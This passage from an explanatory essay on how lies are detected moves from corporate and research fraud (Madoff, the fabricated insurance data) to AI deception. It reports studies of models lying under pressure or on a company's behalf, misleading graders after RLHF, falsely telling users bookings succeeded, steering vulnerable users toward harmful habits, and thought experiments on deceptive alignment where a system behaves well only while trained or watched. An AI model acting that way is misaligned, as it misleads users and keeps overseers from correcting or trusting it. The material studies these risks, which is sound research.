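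If a share φ of companies are committing fraud and each fraud has a probability q of coming to light, then a share φq of companies are exposed. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that fraud came to light at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then φ is 9% and q is normally one third. Other assumptions give different answers:

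| Assumption | Other companies committing fraud | Frauds normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud equally common, all of it exposed at Andersen's clients | 9% | 33% |
| Fraud equally common, 80% of it exposed at Andersen's clients | 11.25% | 27% |
| Fraud 1.5 times as common at Andersen's clients, all of it exposed there | 6% | 50% |

Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one third of frauds are detected in normal times. They call the remaining two thirds a lower bound on the undetected share, since the new auditors probably missed some frauds. Other companies may also have faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which would make the estimated rate of normal detection too high.

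The third row of the table shows the main reason the estimate might be too high. If Andersen had attracted dishonest clients or let clients get away with more, the higher rate of exposure among its clients would partly reflect more fraud. Dyck and colleagues argue that Andersen's clients were not unusually fraudulent before the collapse. The estimate would also be too high if suspicion of Andersen led people to accuse honest companies or treat borderline accounting as fraud.

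Dyck, Morse and Zingales infer from the detection rate that about 10% of large US public companies are committing fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. In an earlier draft (2014), they estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven was involved. The estimates depend on choices about which cases to count, so the conclusion that most frauds go undetected is more secure than any exact percentage.

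In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Detection relied more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Individuals similarly tend to discover lies through other people or physical evidence. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or could earn a reward. An employee who exposes a fraud may lose her job, while most of the benefit goes to shareholders, unlike in the inspection game, where the customer benefits from the lies he catches.

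### Bernard Madoff and the unmade telephone call

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, sent his clients statements showing steady profits from trades he had never made. When clients wanted money, he paid them with other clients' deposits, a fraud known as a *Ponzi scheme*. By his own account the fraud began in the early 1990s, and it lasted until December 2008.

Most of Madoff's clients had no easy way to check his claims, because he held their investments himself and printed the statements. They could test him by withdrawing money, but he could pay as long as only a few did so at once.

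The SEC could have checked whether Madoff's trades were real, because real trades leave records with other organisations, including the Depository Trust Company, which holds US securities centrally. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, published in 2009, found that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992. It had carried out three examinations and two investigations but never properly verified the trading with an independent party.

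The agency came close to catching Madoff several times. In 1992, examiners wanted to see the Depository Trust Company's records, but they asked Madoff for copies instead of asking the company, which left him in control of the evidence. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter requesting trading data from the body that supervised brokers, but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company and expected a telephone call to expose him within days, but nobody followed it up. Investigators did ask the brokers' supervisory body about his options on a particular date and learned that he had none, but they took the matter no further.

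The inspector general found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced the staff. Many were inexperienced, and they accepted explanations they could have checked, even when his answers were evasive or contradictory.

These failures look worse in hindsight, because the inspector general knew which complaint mattered. A regulator that fully investigated every serious complaint would spend a lot of time on honest firms. But asking the Depository Trust Company what Madoff held would have taken little work, and the answer could not have depended on how convincing he was.

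The fraud ended when the financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion back at around the same time. Madoff couldn't pay, confessed to his sons, and was arrested the next day. By asking for their money, the clients had unintentionally checked whether he had it, which the SEC had not done.

### The study of honesty with invented data

Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman claimed in a 2012 paper that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. They reported two laboratory experiments and a field experiment involving 13,488 car-insurance policies. Customers had to report their mileage, and understating it could lower their premiums. Those who signed at the top reported driving more.

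For years, other researchers did not have the file of field data, so they could repeat the experiments but not check the data. In 2020 the original authors and two colleagues reported six studies that had failed to reproduce the laboratory findings. A failed replication is evidence against a result, but it doesn't show that anyone invented data, since the first result may have been due to chance.

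The 2020 paper also made the field data public. Anonymous researchers examined the file and shared their findings with the three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada, which published the evidence in August 2021. Most real drivers cover close to a typical distance and a few drive very long distances, but the mileages in the file were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none above that. People who read a number off a dashboard often round it, but the final readings showed no sign of rounding. Many rows also seemed to be copies of others with small random amounts added.

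According to The Volokh Conspiracy, one of the authors said these analyses had convinced him that the data were fraudulent, and he and two co-authors had asked the journal in July 2021 to retract the paper. The journal retracted it that September. Ariely had supervised the field experiment, but Data Colada's *Clusterfake* says that nobody knows for sure who fabricated the data. Ariely has denied doing it.

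The same post raised problems with one of the laboratory experiments. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, and that record suggested that somebody had moved several rows between experimental groups. In 2023 Harvard told Bazerman that somebody had added and altered data in that experiment, according to a Chronicle of Higher Education article quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2023). Bazerman said he had nothing to do with the changes.

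Outsiders could not have found the invented mileages before 2020, and it then took them about a year. But at least one co-author besides Ariely had received the field data before publication, and a simple chart of the mileages would have revealed the problem. Co-authors normally trust each other's data, and checking can feel like an accusation.

Ariely told BuzzFeed News that science works over time and "things fix themselves". The researchers at Data Colada thought it a failure of science that exposure had taken so long and had depended on frightened whistleblowers and bloggers. The forgery was also crude. Someone who had invented mileages with a realistic spread and the usual rounding would have left much less evidence, so careless forgers are probably overrepresented among exposed cases.

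## How the theory applies to artificial agents

Bernard Madoff knew that his trades were fictitious and intended his clients to believe they were real. A computer program may have no knowledge or intentions in that sense. If it has none, it cannot lie under the traditional definition, even if it produces false statements. Some researchers have therefore defined belief and intention in terms of behaviour, while others have defined deception without referring to either.

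### Belief and intention as behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors took the behavioural approach in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They used *structural causal games*, diagrams of chance events and agents' decisions and payoffs, with arrows from each item to those it affects. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions roughly as follows.

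- An agent **believes** a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false.
- An agent **intends to cause** an outcome if it would be just as willing to act in some other way were that outcome certain to happen anyway.
- Agent S **deceives** agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

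One example is a war game. An army is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength, but its enemy sees only whether it defends or retreats. The army gets 2 points if the enemy does not attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The enemy gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or not attacking a strong one, and otherwise nothing.

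A weak army that retreats reveals its weakness and gets a payoff of 1. If it defends, the enemy leaves it alone and it gets 2. Weak and strong armies therefore both defend, and the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. Leaving a defender alone is the right decision nine times in ten.

In the tenth case, a weak army has deceived the enemy. The enemy believes the army is strong, because the enemy holds back, as it would if it had seen a strong army, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The army intends the enemy to hold back, because if the enemy were certain to do so anyway, the army would retreat and get a payoff of 3. The army does not believe it is strong, because it would defend regardless of what it had observed about its own strength.

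By the same test, the army does not believe that it is weak either, which is odd as an account of belief because the army has observed its own weakness. If the definition required the deceiver to believe that the claim was false, the army's bluff would not count as deception. Biologists' definitions would also exclude the bluff, because seeing the army defend leaves the probability that it is strong unchanged at 90%. Sobel's definition would include it, because retreating would have revealed the army's weakness.

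An advantage of the behavioural definition is that a program can apply it. Sahbane and colleagues trained agents to play the war game, and without any safeguard they learned to bluff. One safeguard was to train the army as though its choice had no effect on the enemy. It then learned to retreat when weak. But in a second game, the sender could earn something only by telling the receiver which number to bet on, so an agent trained as though its choice had no effect on the receiver learned nothing. Another safeguard tested each new policy against the definition and rejected deceptive ones. This produced honest agents in both games. These games are tiny, and the program checked every possible situation, which would be much harder in a realistic setting.

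*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the definition of intention further. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. By this definition, he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

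The same test could in principle show whether a chatbot misleads users to win their approval. If it would tell them the truth once their approval was guaranteed, then approval was its purpose in misleading them. But behaviour reveals an agent's intentions reliably only if the agent adapts well to changed circumstances. A chatbot might keep flattering people out of something like habit, and the test would then miss the flattery's original purpose.

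### Looser and stricter definitions

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. By this definition, a system can deceive without literally having beliefs or goals. One example is Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. Park and colleagues think that the same behaviour in a person would count as deception, and that this is what matters for managing the risk.

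Park and colleagues' definition of deception also covers some cases that look more like honest mistakes. A language model trained to imitate human writing may repeat the common misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They count this as deception because training that rewards imitation instead of accuracy leads the model to systematically spread a false belief. Under Ward's definition, it would not be deception if the model consistently acted as though the claim were true. The user is misinformed either way, but inspecting the model's internal states would not expose this error, so someone would have to check the claim itself.

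Logicians have instead turned the traditional definition into formulas. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews several and finds only one definition of lying that meets all the usual philosophical conditions. It comes from Sakama and colleagues (2010):

Cᵢⱼp ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp.

Formally, agent i lies to agent j when i communicates p to j, believes that p is false, and intends j to believe p. Similar formulas describe withholding information and "bullshit", in which the speaker asserts p without believing either that it is true or that it is false. Sakama recommends that an agent prefer truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lying. Lying ranks last partly because a liar has to keep later statements consistent with the lie.

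The formulas suit a program with an explicit list of what it knows. In one of Sakama's versions, the agent lies if it adds at least one statement that contradicts this list, and withholds information if it only leaves things out. Language models have no such list, so researchers must infer what a model "believes" from its answers or internal states before they can apply the formulas.

### The role-play objection

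Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model does not literally have beliefs or intentions. It repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word. If the text so far describes a helpful assistant talking to a user, the model continues it as such an assistant would. It can equally well play a liar, but on this view only the character intends to deceive.

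Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object normally sticks to it. A model asked to "think of" one does not choose anything at the start, unless it writes its choice down somewhere. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the model may name several different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. They think the model is just as uncommitted to the character it plays.

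Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Lessons from a Chimp* about research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. A model that appears to scheme may be playing a role. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, and even improvise, but the performance tells us little about what the actor wants or how he behaves off stage.

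A role-played lie can still mislead people. Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that a user who has sent real money to a fraudster's account would get little comfort from learning that the program was only playing a part. Park and colleagues add that if models play roles, the danger is that they will unexpectedly adopt deceptive ones.

This reply is enough for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer, but it does not fully answer the comparison with the actor, which is about prediction. A model that deceives when playing a villain in a story may still be honest when someone asks for help with a tax return. However, Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing models trained only to predict text, and they say it is unclear how well the idea fits models with further training. Developers use that training partly to make a model play the same character in every conversation.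 The more stable the character, the better its behaviour in one setting should predict its behaviour in another.

### Errors, fabrications, flattery and strategic deception

Even if the role-play view is right, it is useful to distinguish the ways a model can come to say something false. Shanahan and colleagues suggest asking for the answer again, sometimes in a different context, to tell them apart. The table applies their idea to the three cases they discuss and extends it to flattery.

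| Type of false statement | Example | What happens when someone asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A model whose training data ends before the 2022 football World Cup says that France, the 2018 winner, is the champion | The answer stays much the same |
| Fabrication | A model makes up details about a book it has no information on | The details change each time |
| Flattery | A model agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed | The answer changes with the user's opinion |
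| Strategic deception | A model selling a used car lies about whatever the buyer doesn't know | The answer changes with what the buyer knows |

*Strategic deception* here means a false or misleading output that contradicts what the model otherwise represents as true and that serves a goal in its task. In the car example, the model lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester can expose the lies by playing both buyers in separate conversations and comparing the answers. This works only because the model adjusts its lies to the listener. If it told every buyer the same lie about the engine, its answers would be as consistent as if it were honestly mistaken.

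These types can overlap. A model may answer correctly when the user expresses no opinion but incorrectly when the user has already made a mistake. The incorrect answer contradicts what the model otherwise represents as true, and if the model's goal is to please the user, its flattery is also strategic deception.

### Payoffs and detection

The economic models described earlier assume agents who choose their words to gain a payoff. These models apply to AI systems mostly by analogy. Except where a source is named, the comparisons below are inferences from the models, not research findings.

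The nearest thing a model has to a payoff is the grade its answers receive in training. After a model has learned to predict text, people or other programs typically grade its answers, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) expects advanced systems trained on careless human feedback to often pretend to have better motives than they do, because such feedback rewards the pretence.

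Suppose a coding assistant has failed to fix a bug. In this made-up example, admitting the failure earns a grade of 0.2, while claiming success earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader discovers the truth. Honesty earns a higher grade on average only if graders catch more than 80% of false claims. This threshold falls to 40% if an exposed claim earns −1 instead of 0, and to 20% if admitting failure also earns 0.6 instead of 0.2. Developers can therefore make up for weak checking by rewarding honest admissions of failure as well as by punishing lies.

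The theory can apply even if the model doesn't want high grades, because training strengthens whatever behaviour received them, much as natural selection preserves a firefly's false signal. Grading normally stops before the public uses the model, so whether training discourages a lie depends on whether the graders could catch it. If they miss a false claim, the model may keep making it even though many users could easily expose it.

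Once a model is finished, its operator can investigate it in ways that are impossible with a person. The operator can put the same question to a thousand identical copies, none of which has access to the others' answers, and can change one detail at a time. If a model lies in 5% of runs, there is about a 95% chance that it will lie at least once in 60 runs. The operator can also examine the computation behind each answer.

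However, someone still has to recognise the lie. If a model writes a proof that its operator can't follow, running the model again produces more such proofs. The operator is then like a patient who cannot tell whether he needed surgery. The problem is smaller when results are easier to check than to produce. For example, someone who could not have written a program may still be able to test whether it works.

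### Reputation and commitment

If a model keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends, it has no future dealings with that user to protect. In the formula for repeated dealing, d is zero, so the threat of losing the user's trust cannot deter any lie.

The developer does have future dealings with users to protect. Because every copy of a model is the same, a lie that one user discovers is evidence about what the model tells everyone else. If a model tells a certain lie to a million people and only one in 10,000 notices, about 100 people will still find out. Unlike a travelling swindler's victims, who may never meet, a model's users can compare notes online.

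This gives developers a reason to train models not to tell lies that users will discover and resent, but less reason to prevent flattery that users enjoy. Users should also be cautious about judging a new version of a model by the old version's good record, because retraining may have changed its behaviour.

A trained model also resembles a sender who has committed to a policy. Its weights, the numbers set by training, fix how likely it is to give each answer to each input until the developer changes them. Min and Ederer's politicians, who had committed to a policy that voters knew, could respond to better lie detection by lying more. Better detection could also lead a model to lie more if training rewarded it for persuading people who knew how often it lied and did not penalise exposed lies. Graders who judge one answer at a time without knowing the model's overall record do not closely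 resemble those voters.

Testers can estimate a model's policy by asking it many questions, which is rarely possible with a politician. But a fixed policy may include behaving differently when a conversation looks like a test. Testers could then measure a much lower rate of lying than users experience.

### Behaving well only under observation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argue that training could produce a system that behaves well only because it expects its trainers to change it if it doesn't. They call this *deceptive alignment*.

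In one thought experiment, a robot moves around a small grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It will make five trips, and the trainers can modify it only after the first and second. If it goes to B during training, they will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice, they will leave its goal unchanged, and it can then go to B three times. A robot that knows this will therefore go to A until training ends.

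In this example, a longer training period would not remove the incentive. Waiting is better for the robot as long as it expects to make more than one trip afterwards and doesn't mind the delay. The robot also fits Ward's definition of deception if its trainers act as though A were its goal. It goes to A to stop them from changing it, since it would go straight to B if it were sure they would leave it alone.

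Hubinger and colleagues think that deceptive alignment requires three things:

- The system has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights. Otherwise it has no reason to care what its trainers will turn it into.
- It understands that training is selecting for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now.
- It expects the threat of modification to end. Otherwise there is no later opportunity to wait for.

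The system would also benefit from knowing when training had ended. It might notice that it had been running for longer than usual, or that it was dealing with the real world rather than a simulation. It could wait for something that trainers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large to factorise yet. Even without such a sign, it might gamble by going to B on randomly chosen trips.

As with Sobel's false friend, a perfect record would not show that the system could be trusted. Correcting its mistakes may not help either. Hubinger and colleagues warn that correction could improve the system's planning instead of its goal, so that it stops making mistakes that its trainers can detect.

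Inspecting the system's internal workings could avoid this problem, but in 2019 they thought the available methods were too limited. They also worried that an inspection method might need to be better at finding problems than the system was at hiding them.

### How likely is it?

Carlsmith considers a more specific version, in which an AI system performs well in training partly to gain power later. He puts the probability at about 25% for a system that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people, assuming that developers use standard training methods on long and varied real-world tasks. This figure is his personal judgment, not an estimate from data. His main argument is that many goals would give a system reason to behave well in training, since power helps achieve almost anything, while goals that lead to good behaviour for its own sake are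 much more specific.

One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubt is that pretending might not protect the system's goal, because training keeps adjusting the weights even when the system performs well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the goal could become fixed at this stage, since it no longer affects what the system does. Carlsmith replies that a goal with no effect on behaviour might instead drift. If it does, the system might behave well throughout training and still end up with a different goal from the one it was trying to protect.

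Planning a deception also takes extra computation, which could make the system slower or worse at its task. Training might therefore favour systems that simply do the task. Hubinger and colleagues agree that this could matter but think the disadvantage may be small when the task is hard. Carlsmith suggests increasing it by putting systems under time pressure and making it harder for them to distinguish real opportunities from traps. Training might also remove goals that conflict with good performance before the system understands its situation well enough to hide them.

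The survey *AI Deception* (2025) claims that systems with enough capability and incentive will inevitably deceive when outside conditions trigger it. "Inevitably" seems too strong. In the inspection game, a supplier who could lie has no reason to if the customer checks often enough, and in experiments many people turn down money they could get by lying. The claim is easier to defend if "incentive" means whatever remains after subtracting the risks and every other motive, but then it comes close to being true by definition.

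Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in principle. Training can reward the wrong behaviour, and models learn from texts that contain many examples of human deceit, so a model could copy a deceptive strategy without meeting Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions. But they think the existing experiments are too weak to show whether current systems scheme. They also question whether a model can "pretend" to have certain aims if it has no stable identity. Researchers can still test part of the theory by checking whether a model behaves differently when it has signs that nobody is watching.

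## Experiments on when language models lie

Testers can question a language model repeatedly, so they can measure how much more often it lies when it has a reason to. Some testers first ask the model what is true. In most of these experiments, the customers, opponents and users are also programs.

### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to measure lying separately from ignorance. Each of its 1,500 items concerns a fact with a definite answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The testers ask the model a neutral question about the fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the fact. They also give the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement for someone who would prefer a different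 figure. Another language model then identifies which version of the fact each answer supports. The testers count it as a lie if the tested model states one version when asked neutrally and another under pressure, and as evasion if its answer under pressure is vague.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Of the ten whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of items) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). None of the models they show gave a clearly honest answer more than 46% of the time. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were no more honest. Honesty correlated negatively with computing power, but in a forum post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

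Some later models do much better, so developers can evidently make this kind of lying rare, though not all of them have. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 unpublished items, so developers cannot train on them, and reports the percentage of items on which a model does not lie. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% in its reasoning mode, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a reasoning mode and 43% for Mistral Medium 3. On the public items, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta.

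A model can score high while often evading, because the score counts only lies against it. Suppose a model answers honestly on 60% of items, evades on 30% and lies on 10%. Its score is 90%, but one in seven of its clear answers is a lie. According to Scale Labs, evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25–35% of responses. A reader of the forum post *The MASK Benchmark* suggested leaving evasions out of the score. One of the researchers replied that dropping different items for each model might make comparisons unfair, though he thought a similar measure in their appendix was equally valid.

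Small differences between models mean little, because the automated judge agreed with human labels on only 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples. The scores also don't show how often models lie in ordinary use, because the item writers were trying to make seven particular models lie, and some items are direct requests for a false claim.

### Lying on behalf of a company

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a newer benchmark that tests current models in a more ordinary setting, customer service. A company owes a customer something, such as a refund, but would rather not pay. The tester first asks the model, with no customer present, whether the customer is entitled to the refund. Only models that answer correctly go on to the scored conversation, so a false denial cannot be due to ignorance of the rule.

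Each conversation has three versions. In the first, the model has no reason to lie. In the second, its private instructions include a business goal that favours refusing the refund but do not mention lying. In the third, the instructions tell it to deny that the customer is entitled to the refund and to invent an explanation. The table gives lying rates for some of the 18 models when the customer was suspicious from the start.

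| Model | Incentive only | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Average of all 18 models | about 24% | about 69% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when told to, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than five times as often as Gemini without being told. So how often a model lies on instruction does not reliably predict how often it lies when lying is merely useful. In five of the eight areas of business, the most common lie was an invented company policy.

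The benchmark also varies the customer's initial trust. Every customer can look up the record and the policy, but trusting customers do so less often. Among the 11 models that lied most, the lying rate stayed near 38% regardless of initial trust. Suspicious customers caught 72% of the lies, and trusting customers caught 32%. About 18% of lies succeeded with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones, or roughly 7 and 22 successful lies per 100 conversations.

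In the economic models, an agent lies when the chance of detection is low enough, so the language models should have lied more to trusting customers. They may not have taken the risk of detection into account. They may also have had no good way to estimate it, because they weren't told how trusting the customer was. The project managers in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment, by contrast, knew the exact chance of exposure. Telling the model how often customers check would make KnownLieBench a fairer test of the theory.

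### Games with and without a reason to lie

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested whether models deceive more when they benefit from it. In their main game, the model and another player each choose A or B, and one can win only if the other loses. The model chooses first, in private, and then writes the other player a message. The instructions don't mention deception, but the model might choose A and write "I've decided to choose B."

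They compared this with two situations in which a false message is useless. In one, every outcome is worth zero points. In the other, the opponent has already chosen before the model sends its message. A model that misstates its choice by accident should do so equally often in all three situations.

Taylor and Bergen registered their predictions in advance and ran each condition 144 times with each of 18 models, many of them from 2023 or 2024. Eleven models misstated their choice more often in the competitive game than when nothing was at stake. Eleven also did so more often when the message could still affect the opponent. The evidence is weaker when the competitive game is compared with a cooperative one, in which both players can get their best result together. Only four models misstated their choice significantly more often in the competitive game. After correcting for multiple comparisons,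 the effect of the payoffs held up in only four models.

The highest rate of false messages in the competitive game was about 50%. A perfectly rational sender facing a perfectly rational receiver would misstate her choice half the time, so that her messages carried no information. A model that wrote its messages at random would also misstate its choice half the time, so the 50% figure alone is not evidence of strategy. The comparison with the other conditions is better evidence of strategy.

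Models trained to reason at length before answering seem more sensitive to the incentive. Taylor and Bergen tested two pairs of closely related models, and in each pair the reasoning version misstated its choice much more often in the competitive game. However, reasoning models usually receive more training overall, so something else in that training could explain the difference. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in 8 of the 18 models. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still sent them fairly often.

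Newer models also break promises in games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the prompt tells a model what it has publicly announced it will do and how many other players have announced the same, then asks it to choose an action that maximises its own outcome. Across six games with three to five players, the average rates of what the study calls lying were 54% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64% for GPT-5 and 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. A broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it, and these rates do not show what a model intended when it made the announcement.

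Counting false statements can miss much of the deception in a game. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which a few "impostors" secretly kill the other players and the survivors meet to discuss whom to vote out. Of the statements classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Another 2.2% were outright falsehoods, 0.7% were concealment, and the rest could not be classified.

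People also preferred evasion to direct lies in the experiments by Alempaki and colleagues. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages overt falsehoods in models but not vagueness. However, the 91.2% figure may overstate deliberate evasion, because another language model classified the statements and also found equivocation among innocent players, who had nothing to hide. It agreed with human judgments on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, so little can be concluded about categories as small as concealment.

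Equivocation became more common as more players were voted out, but no kind of deception reliably predicted who won. The study tested only one model, a fairly weak one. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares 12 models that can process images in a similar game, and finds no statistically significant link between a model's MASK score and how often it won as an impostor. GPT-5, for example, had a high honesty score and won about as often as the average model. With only 12 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a model that resists pressure to misstate facts may deceive well when the rules of a game call for it.

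### Training against a weak checker

All the models in these experiments had finished training. Training can make models deceive more often if it rewards answers that satisfy a grader who cannot tell whether those answers are correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, now well out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common practice of training a model towards answers that people approve of. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote computer programs.

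Human grading is expensive, so developers usually train models against an automatic imitation of it. For the question-answering model, Wen and colleagues tried two imitations, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming model, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the human graders in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

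They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The 35 people judging the passages had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students judging programs had ten minutes. People earned more money for correct judgments. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
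| Questions, imitation of judgments on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that graders wrote.

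The graders used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they were not making less effort. Most graders made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of on a prediction of human approval. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed grading was responsible.

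Graders caught 59% of wrong answers about the passages before the language models were trained on similar arguments and only 35% afterwards, because training had favoured the errors graders tended to miss. Economic models of lie detection, by contrast, usually treat the chance of catching a lie as a fixed property of the detector. These experiments do not establish that the language models lied, because Wen and colleagues did not test whether a model represented its wrong answers as wrong. A model could learn to argue persuasively for whatever answer it reaches.

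Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found clearer cases of false statements. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another old and small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that only the model can see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, even though the error was in the text it had just received.

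In another setting, users talked about personal problems, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The information about these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on how exactly the vulnerable users were described, and it remained even when the description did not call them gullible. Much of what the model told them was harmful flattery, which does not have to include false statements.

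The financial analyst in the model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani had to give credulous and sophisticated investors the same report, but a chatbot talks to each user separately, so the other 98% see nothing wrong to report. A tester who samples conversations at random needs about 150 for a 95% chance of including at least one from the vulnerable 2%. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language showed no change in the model trained with 2% vulnerable users.

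The remedies only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, in the experiment by Kingsuwankul and colleagues, people who had taken an honesty oath turned to ambiguity when they broke it.

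Williams and colleagues had to simulate all their users, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The two studies are more persuasive together than either is alone, because Wen and colleagues used real people as graders but looked only at errors in schoolroom-style tasks, while Williams and colleagues looked at more serious harm.

Competition for customers can create a similar pressure. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small models on the preferences of simulated audiences for sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while in the election setting, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. For social media posts, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, though the starting level of disinformation may have been low. These increases occurred even though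 the models were instructed to remain truthful.

KnownLieBench reports the closest test from 2026, with more mixed results from training a few openly available models. Rewarding models for outcomes that favoured the company did not make them lie significantly more when they had an incentive to, and training them for honesty made them lie significantly less. Training based on grades for deception did not make lies more frequent under the incentive, but it made lies more successful in conversations where the model had no reason to lie. The training was light and the number of conversations modest, so these experiments are weak evidence that commercial rewards are harmless. They suggest that developers should measure how often lies succeed as well as how often models tell them.

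### Covert behaviour and the recognition of tests

Other tests examine whether a model hides its conduct from the people who oversee it. In a large study of this kind, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

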